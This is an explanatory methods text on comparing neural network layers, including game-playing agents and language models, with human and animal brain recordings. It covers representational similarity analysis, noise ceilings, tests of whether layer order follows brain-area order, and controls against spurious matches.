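RSA compares a layer with a brain area without fitting regression weights. xcorr's *How can a neural network be like the brain?* (2023) credits the method to Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's work in 2008. For each of a set of situations, researchers record the layer's activations and the area's activity across its voxels. They then compute how different the patterns are for every pair of situations, first within the layer and then within the area. Höfling and colleagues use one minus the Pearson correlation as the distance, so identical patterns have a distance of 0 and unrelated ones a distance of about 1. The result is two square tables of distances with the same rows and columns, one for the layer and one for the area. The RSA score is the correlation between them.

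Take four moments from a game of Space Invaders. In A, the screen is full of aliens and no bomb is falling. In B, a bomb is falling far from the cannon. In C, a bomb is about to hit the cannon. In D, a single fast alien remains. Four states make six pairs, and each pair has a distance in the layer and a distance in the area. Ranking the distances from 1 (most alike) to 6 (most different) might give this:

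| Pair | Rank in the layer | Rank in the area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| A and C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A and D | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| B and C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B and D | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| C and D | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks. It equals 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between the two ranks in each row and n is the number of pairs. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/210 = 0.886. Höfling's group correlate the distances themselves, but ranks are safer when there is no reason to expect distances in a network and in a brain to grow in proportion.

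The high score of 0.886 comes from six pairs that are not independent observations. Each state appears in three pairs, so one odd recording of state D would distort half the table. A standard significance test does not account for this and treats all 720 ways of ordering six ranks as equally likely. Only 12 of those orderings score 0.886 or more, which gives a probability of 1 in 60.

The valid test is to relabel the four states in the area's table, moving whole rows and columns together, and recompute the score for each of the 24 possible orders. In this example the true order gives the highest score, so the probability that a random order would score that high is 1 in 24, the lowest possible with four states. Real studies use many more. Höfling's group used 102 test clips, which make 5,151 pairs.

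In game recordings, two states seconds apart will look alike in the scans because the blood signal changes slowly, and in the layer because the screen has hardly changed. Game recordings therefore need a comparison restricted to pairs from different scanner runs, which removes this source of agreement. One advantage of RSA for games is that players do not need to have seen the same screens, because the distances come from within one player's session.

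### Noise ceilings

Repeating a stimulus lets researchers estimate the noise ceiling, because the part of a voxel's response that recurs is signal that a model could in principle explain, and the rest is noise.

Suppose a voxel's responses to two presentations of the same film correlate at 0.25. This figure is the voxel's reliability, the fraction of its variance that repeats. A perfect model would predict the repeating part exactly, so its correlation with a single recording would be the square root of the reliability, √0.25 = 0.5. A model with a raw correlation of 0.07 has reached 0.07 / 0.5 = 0.14 of that maximum. It explains about 0.5 per cent of the recording's total variance and 2 per cent of the variance that repeats.

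Averaging repeats raises the ceiling. The reliability of an average of k repeats is kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ], where ρ is the reliability of a single repeat. If ρ is 0.25, averaging ten repeats raises the reliability to 0.77 and the ceiling from 0.5 to 0.88. Two studies with raw scores of 0.07 and 0.12 may therefore have equally good models and differ only in how many repeats they averaged.

The correction multiplies errors as well as scores. For a voxel with a reliability of 0.04, it multiplies the raw score by five, and the reliability estimate is also uncertain when it is that low. Researchers usually exclude voxels with very low reliability. The exclusion rule should depend on reliability, which is the same for every model, and not on the models' scores.

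The first step of this procedure fails for active play because players' actions soon differ. Botos and colleagues found that on the first level of one game, 14 of 21 players had a unique sequence of actions by the fifth move. Across nearly all the games and levels, almost every player had diverged from the others within 10 to 15 moves. A second attempt by the same player doesn't count as a repeat either, because the player has learned something from the first. Botos's group therefore reported raw correlations, which were about 0.07 to 0.10 in visual cortex for the best language models. The reliability of 0.25 above is an illustration, and nobody can compute the true value for these recordings.

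Scores this small are common in fMRI. Botos's group recovered raw correlations from an earlier study by Kumar and colleagues, in which people listened to stories. In the middle frontal gyrus, a region on the outer side of the frontal lobe, the correlation was about 0.04 in both studies. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes classical language areas, it was about 0.08 in the story study and about 0.04 in the game study.

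For future experiments, Botos's group suggest having players replay a level several times after they have mastered it, when little learning remains. They also suggest levels built from corridors, which everyone walks in the same way, and junctions, where players make their real choices. The repeated corridor material would give a ceiling for perception and movement, but probably a poor one for planning, which happens mostly at the junctions.

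The missing noise ceiling does not affect a comparison of two layers on the same voxels, because dividing both scores by the same number would leave their ratio unchanged.

When everyone has seen the same material, researchers can also measure how well one person's brain responses predict another's. Höfling and colleagues computed a lower reference value by comparing people in pairs, and an upper one by comparing each person with the average of all the others. This standard differs from one based on repeats. A model could exceed the pairwise value by capturing something particular to one person's brain, or merely because its predictions are less noisy than another person's scan.

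### What each measure misses

Regression can give each feature any weight. For example, a layer might have 1,000 units, of which 990 respond to the background pattern and ten to the position of the nearest bomb, while a brain area responds only to bombs. The regression puts large weights on the ten units and almost none on the rest, and the layer scores well. The score shows that the layer contains information about bombs, but not that bombs account for much of the layer's activity or that later layers use the information.

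*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) compared image-recognition networks with human inferior temporal cortex. Trained networks accounted for 57 per cent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and fitting the models to the brain data improved the match by a further 124 per cent. The networks contained suitable features, but not in the proportions found in the brain.

The prediction also runs in only one direction, from the network to the brain. A network's activity may predict recordings well even when the recordings predict the network badly, as The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out. This happens when a layer contains everything the area responds to and much else. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) ran a controlled experiment on recordings from IT to see which visual features drive the predictions. Their paper, *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions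 regarding DNN-brain alignment*, concludes that good predictions are not a good measure of alignment.

RSA has the opposite weakness. Because it leaves each unit's output at its original scale, a single dimension that varies widely can dominate the table of distances. Suppose one unit's output varies over a range of 10, perhaps with the number of aliens left, while 100 other units each vary over a range of 0.5. In a squared straight-line distance between two states, the first unit can contribute up to 100, and the others at most 25 in total. If the brain area also responds to the number of aliens, RSA may report a strong match even though the other 100 units have no counterpart in the area.

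Oota's group found an extreme case when they compared one model's activations under nine different instructions. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which The Transmitter notes is equivalent to RSA once RSA includes a step that subtracts the mean. Without that step, the similarity between any two instructions was 0.857 to 0.995. After they subtracted each condition's average activation, it fell to between 0.028 and 0.173. The instructions had seemed interchangeable because a large constant offset that did not depend on the game dominated the activations. For one instruction, the offset made up 97.3 per cent of the total.

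The number of recorded cells also affects the score. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) compared two separate sets of electrodes in the same region of the same animal, where the true similarity should be 1, and the usual CKA estimates were much too low when the sets were small. A corrected estimate put the similarity between different animals at about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. A layer's score may therefore fall from V1 to IT simply because brains differ more in IT. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that CKA can also show similarity that does not exist when there are many features relative to samples.

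### When the choice of measure changes the winner

Because of these weaknesses, regression and RSA can favour different layers. For example, a brain area might respond to the exact position of a bomb. In layer P, a few weak units encode that position precisely, while strong units encode the background. In layer Q, the strongest units indicate roughly whether a bomb is near, and no unit encodes where it is. Regression would favour P because it contains the precise position, whereas RSA would favour Q because the distances between Q's activity patterns depend mostly on whether a bomb is near.

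Reversals occur with real models too. Höfling and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Soni and colleagues and by Ahlert and colleagues, in which different measures ranked the same models inconsistently. Soni and colleagues, who revised their paper in July 2026, conclude that the lessons drawn from comparing networks with brains depend strongly on the measure. Höfling and colleagues found a milder disagreement in their own comparison. The same family of video models came first under both regression and RSA. Under regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity as well as other people's brains did, but RSA showed no similar sign that the models had caught up. The method therefore affects whether models appear as similar to a person's brain as other people's brains are.

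Researchers do not agree on how to choose a similarity measure. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) judges measures by whether they give low similarity scores to systems that behave differently. It describes which measures meet this standard as an open question. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) looks for the kind of mapping needed to turn one animal's responses in an area into another's, then allows a model only that kind of mapping. A mapping that is too strict would make two healthy brains look different, while one that is too loose would make different areas of the same brain look alike.

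The wording of a claim about an agent can guide the choice between regression and RSA. Regression tests whether a layer contains the information that V4 carries, and RSA tests whether the layer groups game situations as V4 does. A regression score does not test the second claim, so making both claims requires both scores.

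## Testing whether the order of layers follows the order of brain areas

An alignment score compares one layer with one brain area, so testing whether earlier layers match earlier areas and later layers match later ones requires scoring every layer against every area. Researchers then have to reduce this grid of scores to a number that measures order and work out how often noise alone would produce that number.

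### From a grid of scores to an order

Most studies keep only the layer with the highest alignment score for each brain area. The researchers then check whether this layer comes later in the network as they go through the areas in an order they fixed beforehand. A rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree, and a slope measures how many layers the best match moves from one area to the next.

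Suppose an agent has four layers, and its alignment scores in four visual areas come out like this:

| Area | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 1 |
| V2 | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.100 | 2 |
| V4 | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.101 | 3 |
| IT | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 4 |

The rank correlation between areas and best layers is 1.0, and the slope is one layer per area. Four areas can be ordered in 24 ways, and only one gives a correlation of 1.0, so the p-value from shuffling the areas is 1/24, or about 0.04. The ordering is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

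But the scores within each row differ by 0.003 or less. If the standard error of the difference between two layers is 0.01, the largest gap is less than a third of the standard error, and different layers would probably score best in a second recording. The scores then give no reason to prefer any layer in any area. Noise alone could have produced the perfect correlation, and a researcher who tries several sets of layers or regression settings will eventually find it. A looser pattern, in which the best layer moves later at least once and never moves back, is even easier to get by chance. If the best layer for each area were chosen at random and independently, 31 of the 256 possible outcomes, or about 12 per cent, would fit that pattern.

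One remedy is to calculate an average depth for each area from all the layer numbers, weighting each by its score. In this example, the averages run only from 2.49 in V1 to 2.51 in IT. Their rank correlation is still 1.0, but the slope falls from one layer per area to 0.008. Researchers can also recompute the best layers on many random resamples of the people or scanner runs and report how often the order stays the same.

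A small shift in the best layer can also produce a high rank correlation. If the best layers were 3, 3, 3 and 4, the correlation would be 0.77, although three of the four areas share a layer. The slope would be 0.3. Reporting both numbers, with the full curve of scores for each area, prevents most misreadings.

Nonaka and colleagues introduced the brain hierarchy score in their comparison of 29 image-recognition networks. To calculate it, they find the layer that best predicts each voxel's activity and the brain area whose activity best predicts each network unit. They then compute the rank correlation between layers and areas for each direction of prediction and average the two. Using both directions makes it harder for a layer to be chosen merely because it has so many features that some of them fit. When they altered the networks, they found that a single path of layers, each feeding the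 next, with units that pool over wide parts of the image, was critical to a high score.

### Matching all the layers at once

When each area picks its best layer separately, several areas can pick the same layer while other layers go unused. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, match all the layers together. Optimal transport is a mathematical method for moving a quantity from a set of sources to a set of destinations at the lowest total cost. Here the sources are L layers and the destinations are M brain areas (or the layers of another network). The method has three steps:

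1. For each layer ℓ and area m, pair the layer's units with the area's voxels as cheaply as possible. The cost of a pair is one minus the correlation between their responses to the same pictures. The total is C(ℓ, m), the cost of matching that layer to that area.
2. Choose the weights P(ℓ, m) that make the sum of P(ℓ, m) × C(ℓ, m) as small as possible. Each layer must give out a total weight of 1/L, and each area must receive 1/M.
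3. Use the weights to predict one system's responses from the other's on pictures left out of the fit.

With equal numbers of layers and areas, the cheapest solution pairs them one to one. With twelve layers and four areas, each area receives weight from several layers. Shah and Khosla then measure order with

H = 1 − Σ P(ℓ, m) × |(ℓ − 1)/(L − 1) − (m − 1)/(M − 1)|.

The term between the bars is the distance between a layer's relative depth and an area's relative position, so H is 1 when each layer matches the area at the same relative position.

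This score is easy to misread because a complete lack of order does not give zero. With four layers and four areas, spreading every layer evenly over all the areas gives 0.58, and a fully reversed order gives 0.33. If every layer is matched to the same area at one end, H is 0.50. One of the simpler methods that Shah and Khosla used for comparison gives this value for all ten pairs of vision models.

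They first matched people with each other, using fMRI from four people who had seen the same 1,000 photographs. They divided each person's visual cortex into seven regions, and H was 1.00 for all six pairs. Shuffling the matches between regions cut the prediction score for the closest pair from 0.244 to 0.135. Choosing the best match for each region separately gave an H between 0.93 and 0.98, so joint matching added little here.

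The match between people and vision models was much weaker. Shah and Khosla describe the correspondences as "partial but inconsistent" and give no value of H for them. For the largest model, shuffled layers predicted slightly better than the optimised matches in all four people. For the other three models, the optimised matches were better by only 0.003 to 0.010. A variant that also rotates each layer's activations predicted better, but Shah and Khosla report no shuffled control for it.

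Requiring every layer to give out its full share also has a drawback. The method assigns a counterpart even to a layer that has none in the brain, so it can't show that part of an agent resembles nothing in the recordings.

### Vision: the ordering and its revision

The match between the order of layers and the order of brain areas has been reported for longest in vision, where the network and the person are both shown photographs. Güçlü and van Gerven reported it with fMRI in 2015, and Cichy and colleagues with fMRI and MEG in 2016. Cichy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between layer number and the time of the best match. The relationship was weak and negative among the first four layers, and later layers clearly matched later brain activity only within the last four layers. The correlation was 0.44 for a network trained to recognise scenes, while a network trained on images of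 noise showed no order (−0.04).

Cichy and colleagues also compared the networks within individual brain areas. The untrained network matched V1 better than the network trained on objects did, but it matched IT worse. A high score in V1 is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything brain-like.

Two later studies changed how the ordering can be interpreted. In Sexton and Love's test, late layers worked best for every area, which amounts to a slope of about zero. St-Yves and colleagues built a branched network that predicted the areas accurately without any ordering. St-Yves and colleagues attributed part of the ordering to how designers connect the layers, and Nonaka's finding about single paths fits that explanation.

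Evidence from other architectures supports this reading. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, in ten people viewing photographs. It compared six convolutional networks with two transformers, networks in which every part of an image can influence every other part at each layer. The convolutional networks matched the recordings best in their earliest layers and worse with depth, while the transformers kept a strong match in their deep layers. One convolutional network, CORnet-S, has stages named V1, V2, V4 and IT after the brain areas, but its IT stage scored as low as the deepest layers of the other convolutional networks. The 17 electrodes lay over the back of the head, so the study shows how well each depth matches visual responses in general but can't assign a layer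 to a brain area.

A model's layers may not run from simple to abstract. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, rewrote each layer's activations as a larger set of features, of which only a few are active for any picture. They then assigned each voxel to the layer containing the feature most similar to it. In CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, early layers already used low-level information to build high-level meaning, and later layers carried both. Layer number would therefore be a poor measure of how abstract a layer of CLIP is.

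Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, tested gradients, a different signal from the same kind of network. Most networks learn by backpropagation, an algorithm that measures the error in the network's output and then works backwards from the last layer to the first, computing a gradient at each one. The gradient specifies how a change in that layer would alter the error. If the brain learned in a similar way, signals resembling gradients should appear after signals resembling activations and travel from later areas back to earlier ones.

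The researchers used fMRI from eight people, MEG from four, and DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. They ordered brain regions by distance from V1 and kept the third that the model predicted best. For activations, regions further from V1 matched deeper layers (a correlation of 0.35). For gradients, the relationship tended to reverse (−0.27). In the MEG data, the activations of deeper layers matched later brain signals, whereas the gradients of all layers matched best at the same moment. Gradients still predicted some brain activity that activations did not, mostly in higher visual areas.

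Both correlations are weak. Distance from V1 accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in best layer for activations and about 7 per cent for gradients. Neighbouring regions have similar signals, so the reported p-values of 0.005 and 0.04 are probably too low. Still, the result suggests that a shared order of activations is not good evidence that the model and the brain learn in the same way.

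Much of this evidence comes from one public set of scans of eight people viewing photographs. Mao, Raugel, Shah and Khosla, and St-Yves all used it, as did the two studies of language models below, so their findings agree partly because they describe the same eight people.

### Language models and the missing early layers

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with the photograph scans, giving the language models written captions of the pictures. They divided each model into eight segments of equal depth. The match for vision models grew with depth and was highest in the last three segments, whereas the match for language models peaked between the third and fifth segments and then stayed fairly level.

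Because these curves average over the brain, they could peak in the middle layers whether or not the order of layers follows the order of brain areas. Every area might match middle layers best, or early areas might match early layers and late areas late ones, which would average out to the middle. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) analysed the areas separately in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*. Across 37 models, the best-matching layer of the vision models grew deeper from the back of the cortex towards the front. Language models mainly matched one region on the side of the brain, which responds to people, animals and movement, and matched early visual areas barely or not at all.

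Within that one region, the language models already matched at the first layer, and the match rose through later layers before levelling off. Models with a higher first-layer score also reached a higher plateau, with a correlation of 0.97. The match therefore seems to depend largely on which words the caption contains, and little on how the deeper layers process them. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla attribute the missing progression to the input, because a caption is already an abstract description, whereas the brain and a vision model must start from light and dark patches.

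A language-model agent that reads a written description of a game, like those in the study by Botos and colleagues, has no layers that turn pixels into objects. There is no reason to expect its early layers to match V1, so a test of ordering across the visual system would be unfair. A fairer test would cover only areas that plausibly start from the same information. Oota and colleagues avoided the problem by using models that take in the game's images. They found that the match with visual areas peaked in earlier layers, and the match with motor and prefrontal areas in later ones.

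### Game-playing agents

The most widely cited test on a game-playing agent is *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* (Cross, Cockburn and colleagues, 2021). Cross and colleagues scanned six people for 4.5 hours each, split equally between Pong, Space Invaders and Enduro, a driving game. They trained a DQN on each game without any human data, then showed it the frames that the players had seen. The network had four hidden layers, three of them convolutional. They reduced each layer to 100 principal components so that larger layers had no advantage, and used all four layers together to predict each voxel's activity.

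The layers contained information relevant to the players' choices. A simple classifier could use them to tell whether a player was moving left or right in 84 per cent of cases in Enduro, 75 per cent in Pong and 68 per cent in Space Invaders, against 50 per cent by chance. The network predicted brain activity best along the dorsal stream, which runs from early visual cortex up into the parietal lobe and helps guide movement. It also predicted activity in motor and premotor areas.

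Cross and colleagues compared the DQN with four control models:

- the player's button presses;
- principal components of the screen's pixels;
- a DQN trained on one of the other games;
- a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild the screen without any information about rewards or actions.

The DQN beat all four alternatives across the games, except in one participant. Both control networks beat the pixel components, so some of the match comes from non-linear image processing that does not depend on learning the particular game.

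Cross and colleagues examined how much weight the regression gave to each layer in each brain region, and they "did not find a gradient of abstraction" from early layers and areas to later ones. The weights showed no clear gradient in Pong or Enduro. In Space Invaders, layers 1 and 2 had smaller weights in parietal, motor and frontal regions than in early visual ones. Layer 3 had large weights in every region in all three games.

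Regression weights are a weak test of order because, when two layers carry similar information, the regression can shift weight between them with little effect on its predictions. In Enduro, all four layers were very similar. The study therefore does not support an ordering, but it does not rule one out.

Cross and colleagues suggest that their network was too shallow. In Pong, its first layer grouped moments of play in nearly the same way as the screen image did, with a correlation of 0.9. Only layers 3 and 4 grouped moments by the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.55. The eye and the structures between it and the cortex process an image heavily before it reaches V1, so V1 may have no counterpart before layer 3. A deeper network might show an ordering that starts at layer 3.

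Cross and colleagues did find increasing abstraction across brain areas, but by comparing features within a single layer. Layer 3 has 64 filters, each detecting one kind of feature across the screen. They measured how well each filter predicted activity in each brain region and how little it revealed about irrelevant details. In Enduro, the irrelevant details were the weather and time of day, which change the colours of the screen but not how a player should steer. In Space Invaders, the irrelevant detail was the number of aliens left.

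Early visual areas preferred filters that still carried these details, while later dorsal and parietal areas preferred filters that ignored them. In Enduro, a parietal region had the highest or second-highest preference for such filters in all six people. This supports a hierarchy of abstraction in the brain. In the agent, however, one layer contained both the concrete and the abstract features, so layer depth alone would not have revealed the difference.

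Later papers sometimes cite Cross and colleagues as evidence that early layers match early visual areas and later layers match later areas. *Behavioral imitation with artificial neural networks leads to personalized models* (Kemtur, Paugam and colleagues, 2026) is one example. The original study is worth reading before citing it for this claim.

Kemtur and colleagues ran their own test on four people playing the action game Shinobi III. After cleaning the data, they had 5.4 to 7.2 hours of scans per person. They trained a separate network to imitate each player. Each network had four convolutional layers followed by long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which carry information forward from earlier frames. On sessions left out of training, each network's action matched its player's 62 to 68 per cent of the time, out of 128 possible button combinations.

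The researchers compared features from the first two convolutional layers with features from the last convolutional layer and the LSTM. The early set added most in early visual cortex. The late set added most in higher visual and motor areas and in somatosensory areas, which process touch and body position. This fits an ordering, but the researchers did not compute an order score, and two groups can't show a progression. A random assignment would also give the expected direction half the time. The pattern appeared in all four people, which makes chance less likely, but either depth or the LSTM's memory could have produced the split.

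*Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* gives the strongest evidence so far that the order of layers in a game-playing agent follows the order of brain areas. A group in Dresden scanned 23 people playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro and compared three networks. A standard DQN and a more heavily trained version called Ape-X were feed-forward, while the third network, SEED, also had an LSTM layer. In Breakout, SEED averaged 768 points per game, against 70 for the participants and 43 for the standard DQN.

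SEED predicted brain activity best, and most of its advantage came from the layer after the LSTM. The researchers assigned each voxel to the SEED layer that predicted it best, then compared the share of voxels assigned to early layers (the three convolutional ones) with the share assigned to late layers (the LSTM and the layer after it). The early layers' share was larger in V1 and V2 than in parietal, premotor and lateral prefrontal areas. The researchers note that earlier game studies with feed-forward DQNs found no such gradient, and suggest that memory may produce it.

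Three findings complicate that explanation. First, the convolutional layers showed no order within visual cortex, so the ordering is again mostly a split between layers without memory and layers with it. Second, early layers also took a relatively large share in primary motor cortex, which sends out movement commands and should come late in any chain from seeing to acting. In the Shinobi III study, by contrast, motor areas matched the late set. Third, the networks differed in more than memory. SEED had more units than the standard DQN and had trained on about 40 billion frames, compared with about 60 million. The Dresden researchers acknowledge these differences.

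Layer size may also matter. The first layer supplied about 10,000 features, while the LSTM and the layer after it supplied about 500 each. Where the brain signal is weak, as it often is in frontal areas, a regression with fewer features may overfit less, so the late layers could predict these areas better because they are smaller. Cross and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every layer 100 components, and they found no clear ordering in two of their three games. But the two studies also used different networks, so comparing them can't show whether layer size explains the difference. Training SEED with and without its LSTM on the same number of frames, then reducing all layers to the same size, would test both explanations.

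If memory does turn out to be responsible, the ordering would reflect timescale more than feature depth. Higher brain areas respond to longer stretches of the past, so a layer that retains the past would match them better than one that receives only four frames, even if its features were no more abstract. A study that claims an ordering should therefore state whether it tested timescale or feature depth.

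Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, compared mice with deep reinforcement-learning agents. They trained the mice to use a joystick to move an object into a reward zone, and trained the agents on a simulated version of the task. They used calcium imaging to record thousands of neurons in six regions of the mouse cortex: two motor areas, a touch area, retrosplenial cortex (near the midline towards the back), and two regions that they together treated as posterior parietal cortex.

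The comparison used value neurons, which track how soon a reward is likely from each position, and policy neurons, which track the direction the animal or agent tends to move from there. In a search over 1,620 agent designs, the agents that performed well had many of both. In expert mice, 22.9 per cent of the neurons tuned to the object's position qualified as value neurons, compared with 17.9 per cent expected by chance. Among neurons tuned to both position and velocity, 17.4 per cent qualified as policy neurons, compared with 5.6 per cent by chance. Both kinds were most common in posterior parietal cortex, although for value neurons the difference from the secondary motor area was not statistically significant.

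Suhaimi and colleagues conclude that the trained agent most resembles posterior parietal cortex, an area that the DQN also predicted well in human players. This comparison does not test whether the agent's layers follow the order of brain areas. To test that on these data, researchers would have to score each hidden layer against each of the six regions and justify a ranking of the regions in advance. The ranking would be hard to defend, because touch, movement and vision enter the mouse cortex at different places and the regions do not form a single chain.

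## Ruling out easier explanations for a match

An agent's layers can predict brain activity, and even do so in the expected order, for reasons that have little to do with how the agent processes a game. Its activations change slowly because the screen changes slowly, and the fMRI signal is slow too. They contain much of the picture the player sees. They also reflect which way the character is running, and therefore which key the player is holding down. Researchers run controls to measure how much of the prediction score these factors explain.

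The table lists ten controls in a sensible order. The first five need only the existing scans and activations, the next four need other models, and the last needs recordings from game levels not used in the fit. A mistake in an early control invalidates every later comparison.

| Control | Easier explanation | Sign that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test on whole scanner runs left out of the fit | Neighbouring scans resemble each other | The score falls sharply when whole runs replace scattered test scans |
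| 2. Choose the layer on data separate from the final score | One of many layers got lucky | The layer's lead shrinks on new data |
| 3. Give every model the same number of features | More features fit better | Random features of the same number score as well |
| 4. Shift or shuffle the activations in time | Any slowly changing signal would match | Shifted activations score almost as well |
| 5. Add button presses, level and elapsed time to the regression | The layer reflects movement or the passage of time | The layer adds nothing once these are included |
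| 6. Use raw pixels or the game's memory as predictors | Any full description of the game would do | They predict as well as the agent |
| 7. Run the untrained control | The architecture and the input suffice without learning | Random weights score almost as well |
| 8. Use an agent trained on another game | Any visual training would do | The agent from the wrong game scores as well |
| 9. Compare equivalent layers across models | The models differ in depth or size | The ranking of models changes with the layer |
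| 10. Test on new game levels | The regression has learned how particular levels look | The score collapses |

### Splitting the scans and choosing the layer

The resemblance between neighbouring measurements is called temporal autocorrelation. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from an influential 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues to show how much it can distort a result. The 2021 study reported that GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, explained all the explainable variance in one fMRI dataset. Participants in that dataset read short passages one sentence at a time, and the 2021 study split sentences from the same passage between training and test data.

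Feghhi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no information about the text. It gives similar codes to sentences close together in a passage and unrelated codes to sentences from different passages. With the scattered split, this baseline outscored GPT2-XL and accounted for 81.5 and 62.7 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the dataset's two experiments.

The split also changed which layers scored best, which matters for any test of ordering. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found that the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest with the scattered split, but the middle layers scored highest when they left out whole passages. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers summarised each sentence's activations.

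Most of the field avoids this mistake. Hadidi and colleagues checked 28 studies that used other datasets and found one with a scattered split. *Open reviews* (2025), a public review of an earlier version of their paper by a researcher who also builds encoding models, warns against judging such models in general by this result. It also describes a subtler leak, in which rescaling the features by their mean and spread over the whole dataset before splitting it lets information from the test data into the fit.

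Choosing the best layer by its test score also biases comparisons in favour of deeper networks. Suppose a network has 40 layers, each with a true score of 0.05 and a measured score with a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the highest measured score will average about 0.072. In a network with four equally good layers, it will average about 0.060. The deeper network looks better by more than 0.01 although the two are equal. Real layers have correlated errors, so the bias is smaller than in this example, but many of the differences that researchers want to interpret are smaller too.

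Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on some of the training runs and scoring it once on runs they didn't use to choose it. Hadidi and colleagues set their regression penalties on separate validation data but picked each model's best layer by its score on the test data. Botos and colleagues report the best layer for each person, but also plot the median and worst layers to show how much the result depends on the choice.

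### Timing, number of features and simple variables

Jia's test of language models against brain recordings, in which no model passed all four criteria, also shows which controls are hardest to beat. In 196 of 414 comparisons, the model predicted held-out brain activity better than a baseline of simple variables. None of the 414 also beat the strongest control. Jia found that four controls were most often the strongest:

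- the model's own activations, shifted along the recording so that they keep their smoothness but no longer line up with the stimulus;
- random features, as many as the model has;
- random features that also change as slowly as the model's;
- activations with the layer labels swapped.

The last of these matters most for a claim about ordering. If layer 12 predicts an area as well as layer 4 does, layer 4's score is not evidence that layer 4 in particular corresponds to the area.

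*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026), a later analysis, reported a milder result, with 67 of 432 comparisons beating the controls. The advantage appeared only in some places and varied across participants. Both analyses used the same three datasets, but 378 of the earlier 414 comparisons came from MEG, while the later 432 came from electrodes inside or on the brain. The kind of recording may therefore explain part of the difference.

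For game-playing data, Botos and colleagues shuffled a language model's activations within each episode, within each level and within each game. All three shuffles reduced the scores substantially in every group of regions. Shuffling within an episode is the most demanding test because the shuffled activations still come from the right game and level, so the unshuffled activations can score higher only if they track what happens from moment to moment.

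Button presses belong in the regression for the reasons given earlier, and so do variables that simply track time or position. Hadidi and colleagues combined the position of each word or sentence and the rate of words with GloVe, which gives every word one fixed list of numbers whatever its context. They then calculated how much of the language model's score these simple variables accounted for:

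share = 1 − [R²(simple and model) − R²(simple)] / R²(model)

Suppose an agent's layer alone explains 7 per cent of the variance, a simple baseline explains 6 per cent, and the two together explain 7.2 per cent. The agent adds 1.2 points to the baseline, so the baseline accounts for 1 − 1.2/7, or 83 per cent, of the agent's score. In the three language datasets, the simple variables accounted for more than 85 per cent, more than 80 per cent and nearly all of the variance GPT2-XL explained.

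Even when simple variables such as position explain a large share of a match, the match is not necessarily spurious. In one of the three datasets, activity at many electrodes rises through a sentence as its meaning builds up, so position may stand in for the process researchers want to study. The datasets are also small, with five to ten people each, and two of them use short passages or isolated sentences. *Open reviews* notes that a link between a model's skill at predicting the next word and its brain score, which did not hold in these datasets, has appeared in an fMRI sample of 100 people. In a game, the equivalent variables would be the time since the level began, the player's distance through it, and the number of events on screen.

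### Pixels, game memory and untrained networks

A computer game's memory is an unusually strict baseline because it holds the complete state of play. *Brittle Brain Encoding* (Harel, Paugam and colleagues, 2025) used this memory to predict fMRI data from five people playing Super Mario Bros. It compared these predictions with those from the third layer of a trained agent and the same layer of an untrained copy. The memory had 13,321 values, so the study used random projection to reduce it to 3,872, the size of the network layer.

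On game levels used in the fit, all three models explained about 30 per cent of the variance in the best-predicted regions, which lay in the visual and attention networks. For almost every participant, the trained agent scored highest, followed by the untrained network and then the console's memory, but the gaps were small. The console's memory doesn't resemble a brain in any interesting way, so its score shows how well a linear regression can do with access to the game state alone.

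An untrained network can score well because of its design. Feghhi and colleagues traced the surprisingly high scores of an untrained GPT2-XL to each sentence's length and its position in the passage. One step in the network's first layer turns random inputs into outputs with a positive average, so longer sentences gave larger totals when the researchers summed the activations across their words. The model also adds a fixed list of numbers for each position in the text, and these lists distinguish early sentences from late ones even when the numbers are random. Sentence length and position accounted for 98.4 per cent of the untrained model's score in one experiment and all of it in the other.

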